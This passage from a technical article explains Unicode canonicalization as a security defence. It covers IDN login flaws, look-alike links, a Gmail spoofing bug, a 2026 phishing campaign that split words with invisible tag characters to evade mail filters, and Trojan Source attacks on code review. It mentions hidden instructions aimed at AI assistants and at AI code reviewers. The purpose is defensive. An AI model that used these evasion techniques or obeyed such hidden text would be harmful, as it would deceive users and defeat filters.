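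The consequences were serious for login systems. A login service sends a secret code to the application that requested it, and many early services accepted any return address within an approved domain. Microsoft's Edge and Internet Explorer browsers converted the address only after the login service had approved it, so the code could go to an attacker's site. Birch also found related vulnerabilities in .NET, Java, Python and Gmail. Vendors fixed several of them in 2019, but *Lost in Translation* (2025), the abstract of a Black Hat security conference talk, describes attackers still using normalization faults to get past web filters.

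Birch recommends converting names to ASCII before making any security decision, using a setting that makes the conversion fail unless the result contains only letters, digits, hyphens and full stops. This setting also blocks sites with an underscore in their name, which are common on company networks. Python's developers chose a narrower fix. According to Python's bug tracker (2019), the function that splits web addresses now raises an error if normalization would change where it finds the site name, but ignores characters that turn into a full stop.

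For ordinary text, the canonicalizer should include every conversion that a later component makes. For example, if the canonicalizer applies only NFC and the model's tokenizer applies NFKC, a spammer can write "funding" in full-width letters, and the filter will check the full-width word while the model receives the ordinary one. A developer can test for this by running each later conversion on canonical text and confirming that nothing changes. If the canonicalizer is idempotent, a later component can run it again without changing the checked text.

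Decoding has to come first for the same reason. The source of a web page can represent a zero-width space with the ASCII characters `&#8203;`, which a canonicalizer would normally leave unchanged. The invisible character appears only when another program interprets the page. The canonicalizer should therefore run on the text extracted from the page, before the system splits it into pieces for storage or search. If the system joins several documents into one prompt, it should normalize the result again, since joining can undo normalization.

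### Links keep their original characters

A look-alike table is dangerous when a filter applies it to a link before looking up the link's reputation. The table turns a fake paypal.com with two Cyrillic letters into the real name, so the filter finds the real site's good reputation while the user's browser opens xn--pypl-53dc.com. The filter should look up the ASCII name that the browser will use. It can separately compare skeletons, the table's output for each name, to see whether that name imitates a well-known one.

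Gmail once made a related mistake with senders' addresses. Birch describes a mail domain whose ASCII form encoded a zero-width joiner inside the word "email". An attacker who owned that domain could pass Gmail's checks of the sender, which used the ASCII form. Gmail then decoded the name for display, and because the joiner was invisible, the reader saw what looked like an address at a different, genuine domain. If the reader replied, Gmail dropped the joiner and sent the reply to the genuine domain, which was not the one it had checked.

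Birch's remedy is to convert the displayed name back to ASCII and reject it if the result differs from the original. The same test works elsewhere because it detects any conversion that loses information a security check relied on.

### A phishing campaign that split words

In 2026, Microsoft described a large phishing campaign that used tag characters against mail filters. Its researchers had written a detection rule to find e-mails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. The rule matched roughly 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day.

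The sampled messages contained no hidden instructions. The senders had put one invisible tag space (U+E0020) inside financial words, so that "funding" was stored as `fun⟨U+E0020⟩ding`. An exact-match rule for the word would miss it. Microsoft considers machine-learning classifiers the more valuable target, because the extra character also disrupts tokenization.

In the first phase, volume ranged from 1 million to 2.37 million messages on weekdays and fell almost to zero at weekends. By late March weekday volume had dropped by about 80%, and the heavy use of tag characters ended after 15 May. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* notes that Microsoft gives two peak dates, 11 and 26 February. The two dates are compatible because the earlier one comes from a chart covering only about a week on either side of the campaign's start.

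The trick seems to have achieved little against Microsoft's own Defender for Office 365. Layers that did not depend on detecting the tag characters flagged over 99% of the messages. These included sender and link reputation, sender identity checks, and spam classifiers. Defender can also run OCR on an image of the message.

That figure is good evidence for using several kinds of defence, but it doesn't measure canonicalization. Microsoft did not publish detection rates for the same messages with and without the tag characters, or for a filter that relied on the text alone. A 1% miss rate would have meant about 23,700 missed messages on the busiest day, although other layers might have caught some of them.

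The campaign sent its mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system had given messages with invisible characters the same verdicts as the same messages without them, and that it treated heavy use of the characters as suspicious. Both verdicts could still be wrong, and the platform did relay the campaign's mail, although the company did not say whether the same system was running in February.

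Microsoft's main advice is to "normalize before you match" by removing invisible characters from an email's subject and body before any keyword or pattern rule runs. It recommends the same cleaning before an AI assistant reads the email. This order protects both the rules and the assistant, whether the sender uses invisible characters to hide instructions or only to split words.

### Silent removal or a record

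Silently removing the characters also destroys evidence of abuse. Tag characters are so rare in ordinary e-mail that Microsoft calls their presence a high-confidence sign of abuse. A canonicalizer can keep this evidence by returning a record of what it removed along with the clean text. For the word above, the record would list the deletion of U+E0020 after the third letter.

The record needs interpretation because invisible characters also appear in legitimate text. Microsoft's first signature flagged every tag character, so it repeatedly flagged legitimate messages that contained the flags of England, Scotland or Wales. After the researchers excluded those flags, most of the remaining hits outside the campaign came from security gateways, mailbox providers and people testing the technique. Other invisible characters are much weaker evidence. A zero-width non-joiner is suspicious inside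 an English word but normal in a Persian one, and text copied from a web page may contain soft hyphens that nobody added to deceive.

Using the record in a decision also weakens the theorem, because the result then depends on which variant the sender chose. The part that matters most to a filter still holds if the system blocks a message whenever the filter rejects the canonical text or the record looks suspicious. Every hidden variant of a message has the same canonical text, so if the filter rejects one, it rejects them all. Adding hidden characters can therefore cause a message to be blocked, but it can never get a message the filter rejects through.

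A classifier that receives the record as an extra input offers no such assurance. If its training data contained many legitimate Persian messages, it might learn that non-joiners make a message less suspicious, and a spammer could add them to lower the score. The blocking rule also has a weakness. If outsiders can alter other people's text before it reaches the system, they can get legitimate messages blocked by inserting tag characters.

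The system should log removed characters as visible codes such as "U+E0020", not as the characters themselves. Otherwise an AI assistant that later reads the log could receive the hidden instructions the canonicalizer had removed. If the log also records each character's position, an analyst can decode a run of tag characters and read the hidden message.

A warning based on one set of characters also goes out of date quickly. The wider campaign began before it adopted tag characters and continued after it dropped them, so a signature for those characters covered only one phase. A canonicalizer that removes every default-ignorable character would still have cleaned the text if the senders had switched to zero-width spaces, but it would have done nothing against a version with no hidden characters.

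### Source code: warn and leave the text alone

In a spam message, look-alike and invisible characters mislead the software, while the reader sees the intended text. In program code, they can mislead the human reviewer instead. The compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the computer, acts on the stored characters, which may differ from what the reviewer saw on the screen and approved. Boucher named this attack Trojan Source and demonstrated it in twelve programming languages.

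The attack often uses comments, which are notes in a program that the compiler ignores. Bidirectional controls can make part of a comment look like working code, or working code look like part of a comment. In another version, an invisible character splits the two symbols that end a comment. A reviewer sees a short comment followed by a check that the user is an administrator, but the compiler treats the check as part of the comment, so the check never runs.

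Boucher sent the first reports to software makers on 25 July 2021 and published the attack on 1 November. Most of those that responded chose to show the hidden characters instead of removing them.

| Software | Response |
|---|---|
| GitHub (code hosting) | Shows a warning banner and marks the affected lines |
| Bitbucket (code hosting) and Visual Studio Code (editor) | Display the controls as code points |
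| Rust and GCC (compilers) | Warn by default |
| Julia (programming language) | Rejects unclosed controls in comments and text strings |
| LLVM (compiler project) | Added checks to clang-tidy, a separate tool |
| Java (programming language) | Made no change, calling the report "Not a Bug" |

Warnings suit code better than automatic cleaning, which could change what a program does. A program that displays Hebrew may need bidirectional controls in its text, and deleting them would alter its output. Boucher recommends banning only controls that are still open at the end of a comment or text string, since a closed control can't rearrange the code around it. A developer who needs an open control can write it as an escape sequence, which reviewers can see.

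Java's maintainers argued that code-review tools should handle the problem. The developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript, pointed out that Node.js reads a program only when running it, so a false alarm could stop a working service. Boucher prefers defences at several points and thinks compilers should warn anyway, because not every project uses an editor that guards against these characters. GitHub's initial fix covered bidirectional controls but not look-alikes or invisible characters. Rust already warned about some look-alikes, so a project using both had broader protection.

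GitHub also searched more than a billion commits, or saved sets of changes, from January to mid-October 2021 for unclosed controls in code. It found 7,444, of which 98.8% were false positives. Boucher suspects that most came from developer tools that insert such controls carelessly. The remaining 1.2% included similar techniques, such as JavaScript that used the controls to obscure its code, though not necessarily maliciously. Even with so many false positives, checking each result would be little work for an ordinary project, because the search flagged fewer than one commit in 130,000.

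Automated code reviewers need the stored text for the same reason. A canonicalizer that puts characters in display order would give an AI reviewer the misleading version a person sees, while the compiler would build the stored one. The reviewer should receive the code exactly as the compiler does, with a separate warning that lists any hidden characters and their positions.
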